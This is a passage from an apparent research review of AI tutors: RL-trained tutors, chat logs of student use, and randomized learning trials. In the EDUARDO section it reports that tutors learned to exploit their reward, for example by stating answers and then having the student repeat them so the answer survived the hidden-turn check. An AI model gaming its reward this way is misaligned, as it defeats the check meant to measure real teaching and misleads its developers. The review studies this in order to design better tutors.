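| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

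In the second row, the rate of leaked solutions tripled when the researchers rewarded only the student's immediate success. This is unusually direct evidence of where over-detailed help comes from, because the usual explanation for why chat models tend to tell students too much is inferred from how developers train them. However, the reward in this experiment was a simulated student's score, whereas chat models learn from people's preferences.

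A penalty for giving away solutions reduced the leaks. The reward encourages the tutor to tell and the penalty discourages it, so the tutor's behaviour depends on the chosen size of the penalty. A higher penalty tends to reduce the student's success. Tutors with a low penalty stated solutions and also gave the student fragments such as "2+3=?", which leave only arithmetic to do.

When Macina and colleagues later ran a TutorRL model in their own test, it handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The rate is probably high in large part because, as well as stating the answer, they count naming the key method before the student has tried anything and asking a question that does the key step. A tutor that had learned to avoid stating the answer could therefore still fail most of the time.

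### EDUARDO: a test on a new problem

With EDUARDO, the same group tried to remove the conflict between reward and penalty by measuring learning differently. Macina and colleagues used the method to train four tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Llama-3.1-8B again played the student. The researchers did not instruct it to act confused, so its mistakes were real.

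The student takes its test on a problem it hasn't seen. To make the test problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the tutored problems with new numbers or a new story but kept the method the same, which gave 8,671 pairs. In one pair, the tutored problem says that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. The quick way is to see that m² − 2m = 7, so the answer is 8. The test problem says that r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10. The same reasoning gives 14, but knowing only that the first answer was 8 doesn't help the student.

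The tutor could still explain the method in full and leave the explanation in the conversation for the student to read during the test. To prevent this, the software replaces each of the tutor's turns with "(hidden)" before the test, so the student can reread only its own turns. If the tutor explained the trick and the student replied "OK, so it's 8", only that reply remains, whereas a reply like "m² − 2m is 7, so I just add 1" keeps the useful idea available to the student.

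The student attempts the test problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times after the dialogue. The score is the normalised gain, a standard measure in education research:

gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

Suppose the student gets 4 of 16 right before and 10 of 16 right after. The shares are 0.25 and 0.625, so the gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, meaning the student fixed 6 of the 12 failures. A student who goes from 12 correct to 14 also scores 0.5, having fixed 2 of 4, so the formula makes gains on hard and easy problems comparable. If the student gets worse, the score is the difference between the two shares, so falling from 4 correct to 2 gives −0.125.

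A model grader then checks that everything the tutor said was correct, including its verdicts on the student's steps, and that the tutor didn't hand over the solution. A dialogue that fails either check gets a fixed score of −0.2, so the tutor in the example would get −0.2 instead of 0.5 if it failed. The method also reduces positive scores when the tutor's turns are long. A turn of 300 tokens (word fragments), twice the allowance, counts for half.

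### The same gain from teaching and telling

With the unseen problem and the hidden turns in place, the tutor should no longer gain by giving the student the answer. Macina and colleagues checked whether the gates were still necessary by training the smallest tutor with the full method and then without each of its main parts in turn. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model, from MathTutorBench, preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's.

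| Version | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's turns | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the unseen problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, a difference far outside the margin of error. The simulated gain changed by only 0.02, well within the margin of error. The two tutors look equally good by simulated gain alone, but a model grader that read the whole dialogues rated their teaching at 3.66 and 2.80 out of 5.

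One reason is that an answer given by the tutor can remain in the dialogue even when the tutor's turns are hidden. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and then ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's turns. The gates now reject this. Much of the gain also came from the student's own attempts. TutorRL and its untrained base model gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues, yet still produced gains of +0.13 and +0.14.

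The simulated student can probably use a copied method as easily as one it worked out, because the method is in its notes and the test comes immediately. A person who copies a method may not be able to use it the next week. Simulated gain therefore measures whether useful words ended up in the student's turns, which can happen through either teaching or telling. Telling did not change the reward, so nothing in training discouraged it until the gates penalized it.

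The researchers trained each version only once, so a second run might change the smaller differences. The result for the version without hidden turns is hard to interpret because 27% of its turns reached the student empty, and an empty turn can't give anything away. The gap between 31% and 61% is much less likely to be due to chance, but the researchers trained only the smallest size, and nobody has measured the gap in a larger tutor.

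### What training added and removed

The largest EDUARDO tutor started as Qwen3.8-27B. On the same 100 TutorMoments replays as before, the two compare like this:

| Tutor | Prompt | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigour | Avoiding over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | Plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | States the rubric | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
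| EDUARDO-27B | Plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| EDUARDO-27B | States the rubric | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B scored better than Claude Opus 4.8 on scaffolding and on avoiding over-detailed help, but slightly worse on rigour. It also wrote about 155 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply, compared with Claude's 369, which matters when a student is waiting. Once the frontier models had the rubric, they were well ahead on rigour, with Claude scoring 0.92 to EDUARDO's 0.67.

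Adding the rubric to the untrained Qwen model's prompt improved rigour more than training did. The training result is still more interesting, because the reward didn't describe the behaviour that the benchmark scores. A tutor can learn much of that behaviour from a reward for what the student can do alone, and it then needs no special prompt.

Training did not make a model of this size give the solution away less often. In the researchers' own test, the trained and untrained models each did so in 9% of dialogues, compared with 5% and 7% for two Gemini models.

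With the plain prompt, requests for a reason or justification rose from 9.0% of the tutor's moves to 21.8% after training, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%. In one replay, a student had to decide whether Katie's number sequence, which added 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubled, was arithmetic. The untrained model explained why Katie's was arithmetic and told the student to check that option. EDUARDO asked for the key difference between the two sequences, and the student explained it.

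Macina and colleagues describe the rise in requests for justification as a discovery because the reward doesn't explicitly include them. But the training prompt included the advice that students best remember what they "put into their own words", which strongly encouraged the tutor to make such requests. The change is encouraging either way, because learners in the iSnap experiment who had to explain each hint did better later. But EDUARDO has so far taught only language models, and the researchers leave open whether its skill carries over to people.

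Training also reduced the share of moves that left the student to work alone to zero. Scaffolding is supposed to be temporary, but each training dialogue covers a single problem and ends with a test, so the tutor earns no reward for stepping back to build the student's independence over later exercises. A student who did twenty similar exercises with EDUARDO would probably still get a well-chosen question at every step of the twentieth.

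## Records of students using AI tutors

The tutors in the last section practised mostly on simulated students and scripted characters. Real students choose their own questions, ignore advice and leave when they have what they want. Logs of their conversations with AI tutors show how much help they get.

The most thoroughly studied logs are in StudyChat, a public collection from an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025, *The StudyChat Dataset*). Over two semesters from autumn 2024, 203 students used a copy of ChatGPT for seven programming assignments. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", and the students could use it however they liked.

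### How much of the work the replies did

Lee, Park and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST sorted 14,637 of these replies into five levels by how much of the task each one did for the student (*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, 2026). They call this the scaffolding level, but a higher level only means more help.

| Level | What the reply does | Example | Share of replies (%) |
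|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | Declines to do the assignment | 2.2 |
| 1, Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | Asks what happens if a training setting is too high | 2.0 |
| 2, Hinting | Names a concept, a function or the place of an error | Says which part of the program probably contains the mistake | 0.3 |
| 3, Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | Explains a general method for testing a model | 40.3 |
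| 4, Solving | Gives a complete solution to this task | Writes the whole function with the student's own variables | 55.2 |

More than 95% of the replies gave an explanation or a solution. The scale doesn't record whether a reply gives a reason, so a function with no explanation and a function with every line explained both count as level 4.

GPT-4o-mini also classified the replies. To check its labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 replies. They agreed with each other on 95% (kappa 0.90), but the classifier's kappa with their final labels was only 0.55. Most of its errors were confusions between the top two levels. It labelled 57 replies as explanations that the researchers considered complete solutions, and made the opposite mistake nine times. If it erred at the same rate throughout, about 65% of all the replies were complete solutions, not 55%. The combined share of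 the two levels is much more reliable, because the researchers and the classifier each put 291 of the 300 replies in one of those two levels.

The figures for the lower levels are unreliable. The classifier labeled three replies in the sample as prompting, and the researchers disagreed with all three labels.

The true share of solutions may be even higher. Lee and colleagues wanted to see what students did after each reply, so they left out the last reply of every conversation. Their count therefore misses any solution given in that reply.

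These findings come from one course and one old model that had no tutoring instructions. Newer models probably still have the same tendency by default, judging by their TutorMoments scores with the plain prompt.

### What students did next

After a complete solution, the student's next message was most often a request to write something else (29.7%). After an explanation, it was most often a conceptual question (40.5%). Students who want code tend to get it and then ask for more, so this difference doesn't show that solutions make students ask for more solutions. Among students who had just asked the chatbot to write something, the level of the reply made almost no difference, with 48.0% making another such request after a solution and 47.2% after an explanation.

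Students who had asked for writing followed up with code, an error message or other context after 16.4% of solutions and 7.3% of explanations. Some of these students may have been reporting that the solution didn't work. Lee and colleagues warn that the label for these follow-ups doesn't separate a student's own work from text copied from an earlier reply.

Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, also used StudyChat but sorted the chatbot's replies by style. They counted a student's next message as productive if, for example, the student applied the reply or asked a meaningful further question. Direct answers had the lowest rate of productive next messages, at 62.7%. The rate was 79.5% when the chatbot explained before answering and 82.4% when it checked the student's work.

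In this scheme, direct answers and replies that explain first both give the answer, but direct answers include little explanation. Comparing the two therefore provides more evidence about the value of an explanation than about the harm of giving the answer. Students who seemed very confused repeated the same problem after 10.3% of direct answers, compared with 5.3% of other replies. But reply style was only weakly associated overall with what students did next, and the chatbot may have used different styles for different problems.

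Lee and colleagues found almost no hints, while Abrar and colleagues detected a "scaffolded hint" in 74% of replies to students who seemed overloaded. The results probably differ because Abrar's group looked for partial guidance anywhere in a reply, whereas Lee's group judged how much the whole reply gave away. A reply that guides the student through the first half of a problem and then solves it could count as a hint by the first measure but not the second. A rate of hinting from chat logs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

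### Three exams without the chatbot

Students took the course's three exams without the chatbot. Lee and colleagues predicted each student's score from earlier marks and the number of messages of each kind the student had sent. They then added the average level of help the student had received to see whether the prediction improved.

| Exam | Students | Variation in scores explained without the level of help (%) | With it (%) | p |
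|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 173 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 173 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 0.15 |

The level of help added one or two percentage points each time, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

This does not show that detailed help is harmless, because almost every student received almost nothing but explanations and solutions. The study therefore compares students who got slightly more explanations with students who got slightly more solutions. The classifier often confused the two, which would make any real difference harder to detect. Hardly any students had a tutor that mostly gave hints, so the study can't show how such students would have done.

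No one assigned students to a level of help. Weak students may ask for whole solutions because the work is too hard, which would make solutions look harmful, while strong students may ask for them to save time on routine code, which would make solutions look harmless. The baseline prediction already included the kinds of message students sent, which influence how much help they get, so it may have captured part of any effect of that help.

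McNichols and colleagues found in these data that students who asked about concepts or wanted help with code tended to do better in the course, while those who had the chatbot write their reports did worse on exams. The same doubt applies here, because these patterns may only reflect differences between the students who ask for each kind of help.

### Whether students take up the help

A tutor that does hold back needs a student who goes along with it. At Imperial College London, Neagu and colleagues tested whether students do, with two measures that GPT-5-mini scored turn by turn:

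- **Chatbot scaffolding** runs from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the tutor simply tells the student the answer. A 5 means that it withholds the answer and asks one well-aimed question about the student's actual mistake.
- **Student uptake** runs from −1 to +1. A student who answers the tutor's question or tries the step it suggested scores +1. One who rejects the tutor's approach and demands another scores −1. At 0, the two share control.

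A high scaffolding score here means the tutor tells the student less, the reverse of the KAIST scale. The researchers averaged the scores over each conversation. They report a total of 9,490 chats, but the counts in their tables add up to 9,098.

The nine datasets fall into three groups. The first contains benchmark conversations, most with a language model as the student. The second comes from chatbots that their designers had instructed to guide students, and the third from chatbots without such instructions.

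| Group | Dataset | Who takes part | Chats | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | MathDial | Human tutors, simulated pupils | 2,018 | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| | MathTutorBench | Human tutors, real and simulated pupils | 374 | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| | QATD2k | Human tutors, real pupils | 1,971 | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| | PATS | Simulated tutors and pupils | 1,920 | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| Guiding chatbots | CoMTA | Khan Academy's tutor, school pupils | 162 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
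| | RECIPE4U | Writing tutor, university students | 417 | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| | StemChat | Self-study tutor, university students | 422 | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| Other chatbots | StudyChat | General chatbot, university students | 1,732 | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| | MathsChat | Course-material chatbot, university students | 82 | 1.41 | −0.07 |

Students using real chatbots used the help less than the benchmarks assume. One StemChat conversation shows how this can happen. The tutor's scaffolding score stays high until the student explicitly demands the answer, and then the tutor gives it. The short replays in TutorMoments would rarely test this.

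The real pupils in QATD2k had uptake as high as the simulated students, so the divide isn't simply between real and simulated students. The QATD2k pupils were younger than the university students and had a human tutor who opened the conversation with a question, whereas in the chatbot datasets the student usually opened it. CoMTA, the one chatbot dataset with high uptake, also involved school pupils and was filtered for good examples. Any of these differences might account for part of the gap.

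Within the real chatbots, more scaffolding went with somewhat more uptake, with a correlation of 0.35 for the guiding chatbots and 0.31 for the others. Neagu and colleagues call this link negligible, which seems too strong. It is unclear which causes the other, because a cooperative student lets a tutor keep asking questions, while an impatient one gets it to give the answer.

The uptake score is also the less reliable of the two. Two people reviewed 282 conversations and agreed with GPT-5-mini's scoring in 79% of them on average. Agreement was only 57% for conversations where the student followed the tutor but added some thought.

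Students can be more resistant to stricter guidance. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, studied two chatbots in one biochemistry course at the University of Sydney. The first gave answers when students pressed for them. The second was supposed to ask only guiding questions until the student showed understanding. Students' resistance to guidance, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first and 0.33 with the second.

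But students used the stricter chatbot later in the semester, and nearly 60% of that use was in a single exam week. Tired students with an exam in two days might have resisted either chatbot.

### When going round a hint makes sense

Neagu and colleagues argue that students often bypass a tutor's guidance because its approach doesn't match what they need. A guiding question may suit someone who has just got stuck, but not someone who has spent hours on the problem. A student may also have a better idea than the tutor of what to work on next.

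The distinction between instrumental help-seeking (asking for just enough help) and executive help-seeking (handing over the task) is a good way to test this argument. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) gives a typical executive request: "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" The cases below come from the Imperial group's paper and poster. The judgements in the last column are based on the distinction and are not the researchers'.

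| What the tutor did | What the student did | Uptake | Kind of help-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the quadratic formula | Asked whether a different method would work | −0.5 | Instrumental, since the student still has to solve the equation |
| Gave a full worked solution | Posted their own answer | −1 | Probably instrumental, to check their work |
| Explained what a model's score meant | Asked for more explanation | +0.5 | Instrumental |
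| Asked a guiding question | Said "I don't know" | +1 | Unclear |
| Kept guiding the student | Demanded the answer | Low | Executive, at least for this step |

The first two students scored below zero while doing their own thinking. The fourth scored the maximum because the scoring rules count a plain "I don't know" as following the tutor. Uptake therefore measures who steers the conversation, and a student can steer it towards more work or less. The argument is strong for students who change the method or the question.

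It is weaker for students who demand the answer. Time already spent on a problem may justify the request, but the tutor still does that step for the student. Whether the tutor also does the exercise depends on how much work remains. A student who asks for the syntax of one line in a long program still does most of the work, while one who pastes in the whole assignment does none. A log may not show what the student does afterwards, and the researchers say that the two kinds cannot be told apart from the interaction alone.

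### Clicking through to the last hint

Older tutoring systems had the same problem. According to LearnLab's *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren*, a page about software that coached students in using hints, 30% of students' actions in one set of logs were requests for hint after hint, made too quickly for students to read them. Kobler and colleagues cite another finding that 72% of help-seeking in such systems was unproductive, and describe it as gaming, but that figure also includes students who avoided help they needed.

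These students had to click past the weaker hints to reach the bottom-out hint, but an ordinary chatbot often gives no weaker hints first. More than half the StudyChat replies were complete solutions, so even if few students demanded answers, that would be poor evidence that they were doing the work.

When a tutor withholds solutions, students' demands for them become visible, and these demands can be rare. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) analysed 142,526 messages from 309 students in a cybersecurity course at Arizona State University. The tutor, built on GPT-4o, was instructed to guide students with questions. Only 3.5% of messages asked outright for the solution, though students may have asked less often because the tutor had no solution to give.

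Counting such requests also misses less obvious ways of handing over the work. Tompkins and colleagues identified a "reactive" style, in which students repeatedly submitted code and errors, and a "proactive" style, in which they asked specific questions. Exercise completion was equal or higher with proactive conversations in all nine parts of the course. The gap was under 1% in the introductory material and 14.3% in the most advanced. This may be because students who ask specific questions understand more to begin with.

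The older logs also support the idea that skipping to the answer can be useful. Shih and colleagues examined 39 students who had used a geometry tutor and estimated how long each one thought about bottom-out hints. They added two quantities:

1. The time between seeing the hint and entering the answer, minus the time needed to type it.
2. The extra time the student took over the following step, compared with steps that followed unaided work. This stands for reflection on the hint after using it.

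Suppose a student usually takes 8 seconds to enter an answer after a bottom-out hint, including 1 second of typing. The next step usually takes 12 seconds, compared with 9 after a step done without such a hint. The estimated thinking time is (8 − 1) + (12 − 9) = 10 seconds.

Students with longer estimated times learned more, as measured by tests before and after the tutoring. The correlation was 0.48 among 18 students who used the ordinary tutor and 0.41 among 19 who also had to justify their answers. Total time on the tutor predicted learning less well. The samples are small, and careful students may both spend longer on hints and learn more anyway, but the result fits the argument for bypassing. Learning apparently depended on what students did with the answer once they had it, which a measure of uptake leaves out.

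### What the logs leave out

Logs are well suited to measuring how much help a tutor gives. Lee and colleagues suggest using their scale to check whether a new prompt or tutor changes the help students receive. Logs also record when students ask for help and what they ask for. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), students asked how to carry out a task more often in assessed work than in self-study. The difference was 9 to 23 percentage points, depending on how the researchers classified questions. A tutor that works well in voluntary practice may therefore get quite different requests in assessed work.

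*Apriori-based Analysis of Learned Helplessness in Mathematics Tutoring* (2026) found that skipping a problem without using hints was the most frequent pattern among unsolved problems. The software recorded the skips but not the reasons for them, which could have included discouragement, overload or lack of time.

Chat logs also don't record what happens outside the chat. A student who stops replying may have solved the problem, given up, or moved to another chatbot. *HelpCoach* (2026), a study of 44 students using GPT-5.4-mini, recorded code edits and copying and pasting along with the messages. Such records could help show whether a student reworked a solution or pasted it in unchanged, but not whether the student understood it.

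Step-by-step tutoring systems make it easier to study how help relates to later performance, because they record which skill each step requires. In *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, Roll, Baker and colleagues followed 38 high-school students for two months and compared how they used help on one step with their success on later steps that needed the same skill. Chatbot conversations have no such steps unless someone marks them, and if the chatbot also helps with the later problem, success on that problem is weak evidence of what the student can do alone.

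## Experiments that measure learning

Chat logs record how much help students got, but not whether it harmed their learning. Because harm shows only in what students can later do by themselves, researchers measure it with an unaided post-test. The strongest experiments also assign students to tutors at random, so that each group has a similar mix of keen and reluctant students.

Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found strong causal evidence in 20, none of them a high-quality study of students in American schools. In those 20, AI improved students' work while they had it, but had mixed effects on what they could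 do without it. Several large trials have appeared since, and their results also conflict.

Most trials report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.10 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and a gain of 0.30 SD to about the 62nd. For comparison, Stanford SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?* reports an average effect of 0.29 to 0.37 SD for human tutoring.

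### Practice and test scores in a Turkish school

The best-known trial took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students as they practised mathematics. The paper came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty ordinary classes in grades nine to eleven and took up four 90-minute sessions. Students practised in one of three ways:

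- **No AI.** Students worked on the problems as usual.
- **A plain chatbot.** It ran on GPT-4, worked like ChatGPT, and would give a solution to anyone who asked.
- **A hint tutor.** It ran on the same model, but its instructions told it to give hints without stating the answer. It also had the correct solution to each problem and hints that teachers had written.

All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students who had no AI:

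| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint tutor | 127% more | No difference |

These are relative changes. If a class without AI solved 10 of 40 practice problems, a class with the plain chatbot would have solved about 15 and one with the hint tutor about 23. If the class without AI then scored 40 on the test, the plain chatbot's class would have scored about 33 and the hint tutor's class about 40.

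Students with the plain chatbot appeared to do better while using it but did worse after losing access. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's publication, that people may use such tools as a crutch and never build basic skills.

More surprisingly, students with the hint tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who worked alone, but learned no more. The hints probably gave away much of the reasoning, even though they stopped short of the answer. A practice score measures the student and the tutor together, so a higher score is poor evidence of learning.

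### Wrong answers or too much help

The trial doesn't prove that giving answers harms learning or that withholding them prevents the harm, though people often treat it as proof of both. The two tutors also differed in accuracy. The plain chatbot solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, while the hint tutor had the solutions in its prompt. Students with the plain chatbot may have done worse on the test because they relied on it instead of thinking, because they learned wrong methods from it, or both.

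It matters which explanation is right because GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current chatbot would rarely get school mathematics wrong. If wrong methods caused the harm, most of it should have disappeared by now, but if too much help caused it, a more accurate chatbot might do more harm, since students would be more tempted to copy a reliable answer. None of the later trials described below repeated the three-way comparison with a newer model.

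Newer experiments on unrestricted chatbots have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 participants on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading. Participants did better with AI, but after the researchers took it away, they gave up sooner and did worse.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. All of them then took unaided tests, one immediately and one a week later. Students with AI tools scored higher on the first test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. But students seem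 to have chosen how to use it, so the more diligent ones may have been the ones who used it as a tutor.

The two results may differ because the AI took over different parts of the work. In the essay experiment, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The test was about the topic, so the AI gave them more time for the work that prepared them for it. In the Turkish school, the test was on solving problems, which the plain chatbot would do for the student.

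In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke studied 334 university students preparing for an economics exam. One group had only a textbook, and two others could also use a GPT-4 tutor under different rules of access. As the title indicates, students benefited from a tutor they could use freely, which is another reason not to assume that a restricted tutor is better.

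### Generated help against human-written help

Other experiments compare how much people learn from generated help and from help that people write. Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 participants no help, help from human tutors, or help from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) on problems in statistics and three levels of algebra. Only the ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without help, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group helped by human tutors.

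This is weaker evidence in ChatGPT's favor than it seems, because two groups may have learned about the same amount even if one group's gain is statistically significant and the other's falls just short. The generated help also failed the researchers' checks on 32% of the problems, so a school could not safely have used it without reviewing it first.

Trials on ASSISTments, an online platform for mathematics practice, have given similar results. Tithi and colleagues summarise a 2024 trial by Haim, Worden and Heffernan in which students could ask for an explanation written by GPT-3. These students did better than students without support and as well as students who got teachers' explanations. In a 2025 follow-up, Worden and colleagues had GPT-4 check the explanations first, which removed many of the faulty ones, and students learned as much as before.

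Students in these trials gained from explanations of how to solve a problem, even though an explanation reveals far more than a hint. This contradicts the Turkish result less than it seems to, because an ASSISTments explanation is a fixed text about one problem, much like a worked example, and the student can't use it to get the next problem solved too. The comparison with no help also matters, since almost any correct explanation will do better than that.

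### A tutor with a human supervisor

In the summer of 2025, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi tested a tutor that was supposed to withhold the answer (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Eedi is a mathematics platform that many British schools use in lessons. It gives pupils short units of multiple-choice questions. A pupil who gets the first question wrong receives help and then tries it again.

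The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. When they chose a wrong option, 91 of them got a fixed hint that Eedi had written in advance for that option. The other 74 got a live chat. For each chat, the software chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained for teaching. LearnLM was given the question, the pupil's wrong answer and a description of the likely misconception. It was instructed to ask questions that helped the pupil find the mistake, without revealing the answer. A human tutor read every LearnLM draft and could send, edit or replace it.

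The table shows the percentage of pupils' attempts that succeeded after each kind of help.

| Outcome | Fixed hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

The last row is the closest to an unaided post-test, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead over the fixed hint was about 28 percentage points on the second try but only 10 on the next unit, so the second-try result overstates how much pupils learned from the chat.

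Supervised LearnLM almost certainly beat the fixed hint on the next unit. Its lead over human tutors is less certain, with an estimate of 5.5 points and plausible values from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

Neither the fixed hint nor LearnLM was meant to give away the answer, so the trial provides little evidence about how much a hint should reveal. It provides better evidence about fit, since pupils learned more from a conversation that followed their replies than from a message that was the same for everyone who chose the same option. However, the conversation also took more of their time and attention.

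The supervisors approved 76% of LearnLM's drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Of the edits they made, 44% adjusted the pace so that pupils would not become exasperated with a tutor that held back too long. One tutor described LearnLM asking for the reasons behind a correct answer when the child only wanted to move on. Without the edits, LearnLM might have taught less well than these figures suggest. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* makes a similar point about the errors, which the supervisors removed before any pupil could read them.

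The gain may also not carry over to broader tests. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that in a newer study, Eedi's AI tutor helped as well as human tutors did in the moment but did not raise standardised test scores.

### Tutors that hold back in American schools

Khan Academy's Khanmigo is probably the best-known tutor that coaches students instead of giving them answers. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which researchers randomly assigned students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. According to Chalkbeat, the students were low performers, and the comparison group used other digital programs and small-group teaching. Students with Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more than the comparison group over a school year.

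Khanmigo does not seem to have produced that gain. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that access to the AI tutor gave no benefit beyond that of Khan Academy practice alone. Students had to seek out the tutor, and few wanted to. Philip Oreopoulos, who worked on the study, told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student but that most students didn't use it that way. A trial like this can't show whether the hints were any good, because students can't learn from hints they never read.

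Another trial from Oreopoulos's group, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), put the AI inside the exercises. More than 6,000 middle-school students used NUMI, a mathematics practice program. The trial randomly varied whether a student's support included AI and whether the student had to master one exercise before starting the next. A test a week later included material that students had not practised.

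Students with AI progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Their later scores improved mainly when the program also required mastery, and mainly on material from the first exercise, and even those gains were only marginally significant. This is one of the fairest comparisons available because both groups used the same software, with or without AI. It suggests that a tutor's value depends heavily on what the student has to do after a mistake.

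Goblins is a mathematics practice website whose tutor helps students step by step through chat, speech and a shared whiteboard. Goblins says in *The AI math tutor that teaches like you do* that the tutor helps with the misconception but gives "never the answer". *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its use by 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, in the 2025–26 school year. Students were not randomly assigned to use it. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

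The students who did more problems may have been more motivated, and they might have scored higher without Goblins. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial. The finding on use is more solid. Half of the students reached two problems a week, which is high for educational software, perhaps because teachers chose and assigned the problems. However, only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week.

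### Two university trials with opposite results

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to the whole campus. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on the course materials. By default it answered directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer.

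Among sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 SD lower and recorded participation on the course website was 0.90 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

These figures are hard to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. If the assistant affected only the people who used it, the average effect on a user would be

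effect of access / share who used it = −0.37 / 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

A loss of 2.5 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to below the first percentile. A chatbot could not plausibly cause that large a loss in one or two sessions.

So something else must have caused most of the loss. With only 30 instructors, the groups may have differed by chance in how strictly they graded or how much work they put online. Having the assistant may also have changed how instructors ran their courses. Final grades are also a weak test of learning, because they can include homework that students did with other chatbots. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had no clear findings, and the wider launch is still on hold.

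The trial also provides little evidence about tutors that limit their help, because only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term. Jing Liu and colleagues classified students' requests and found that 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work.

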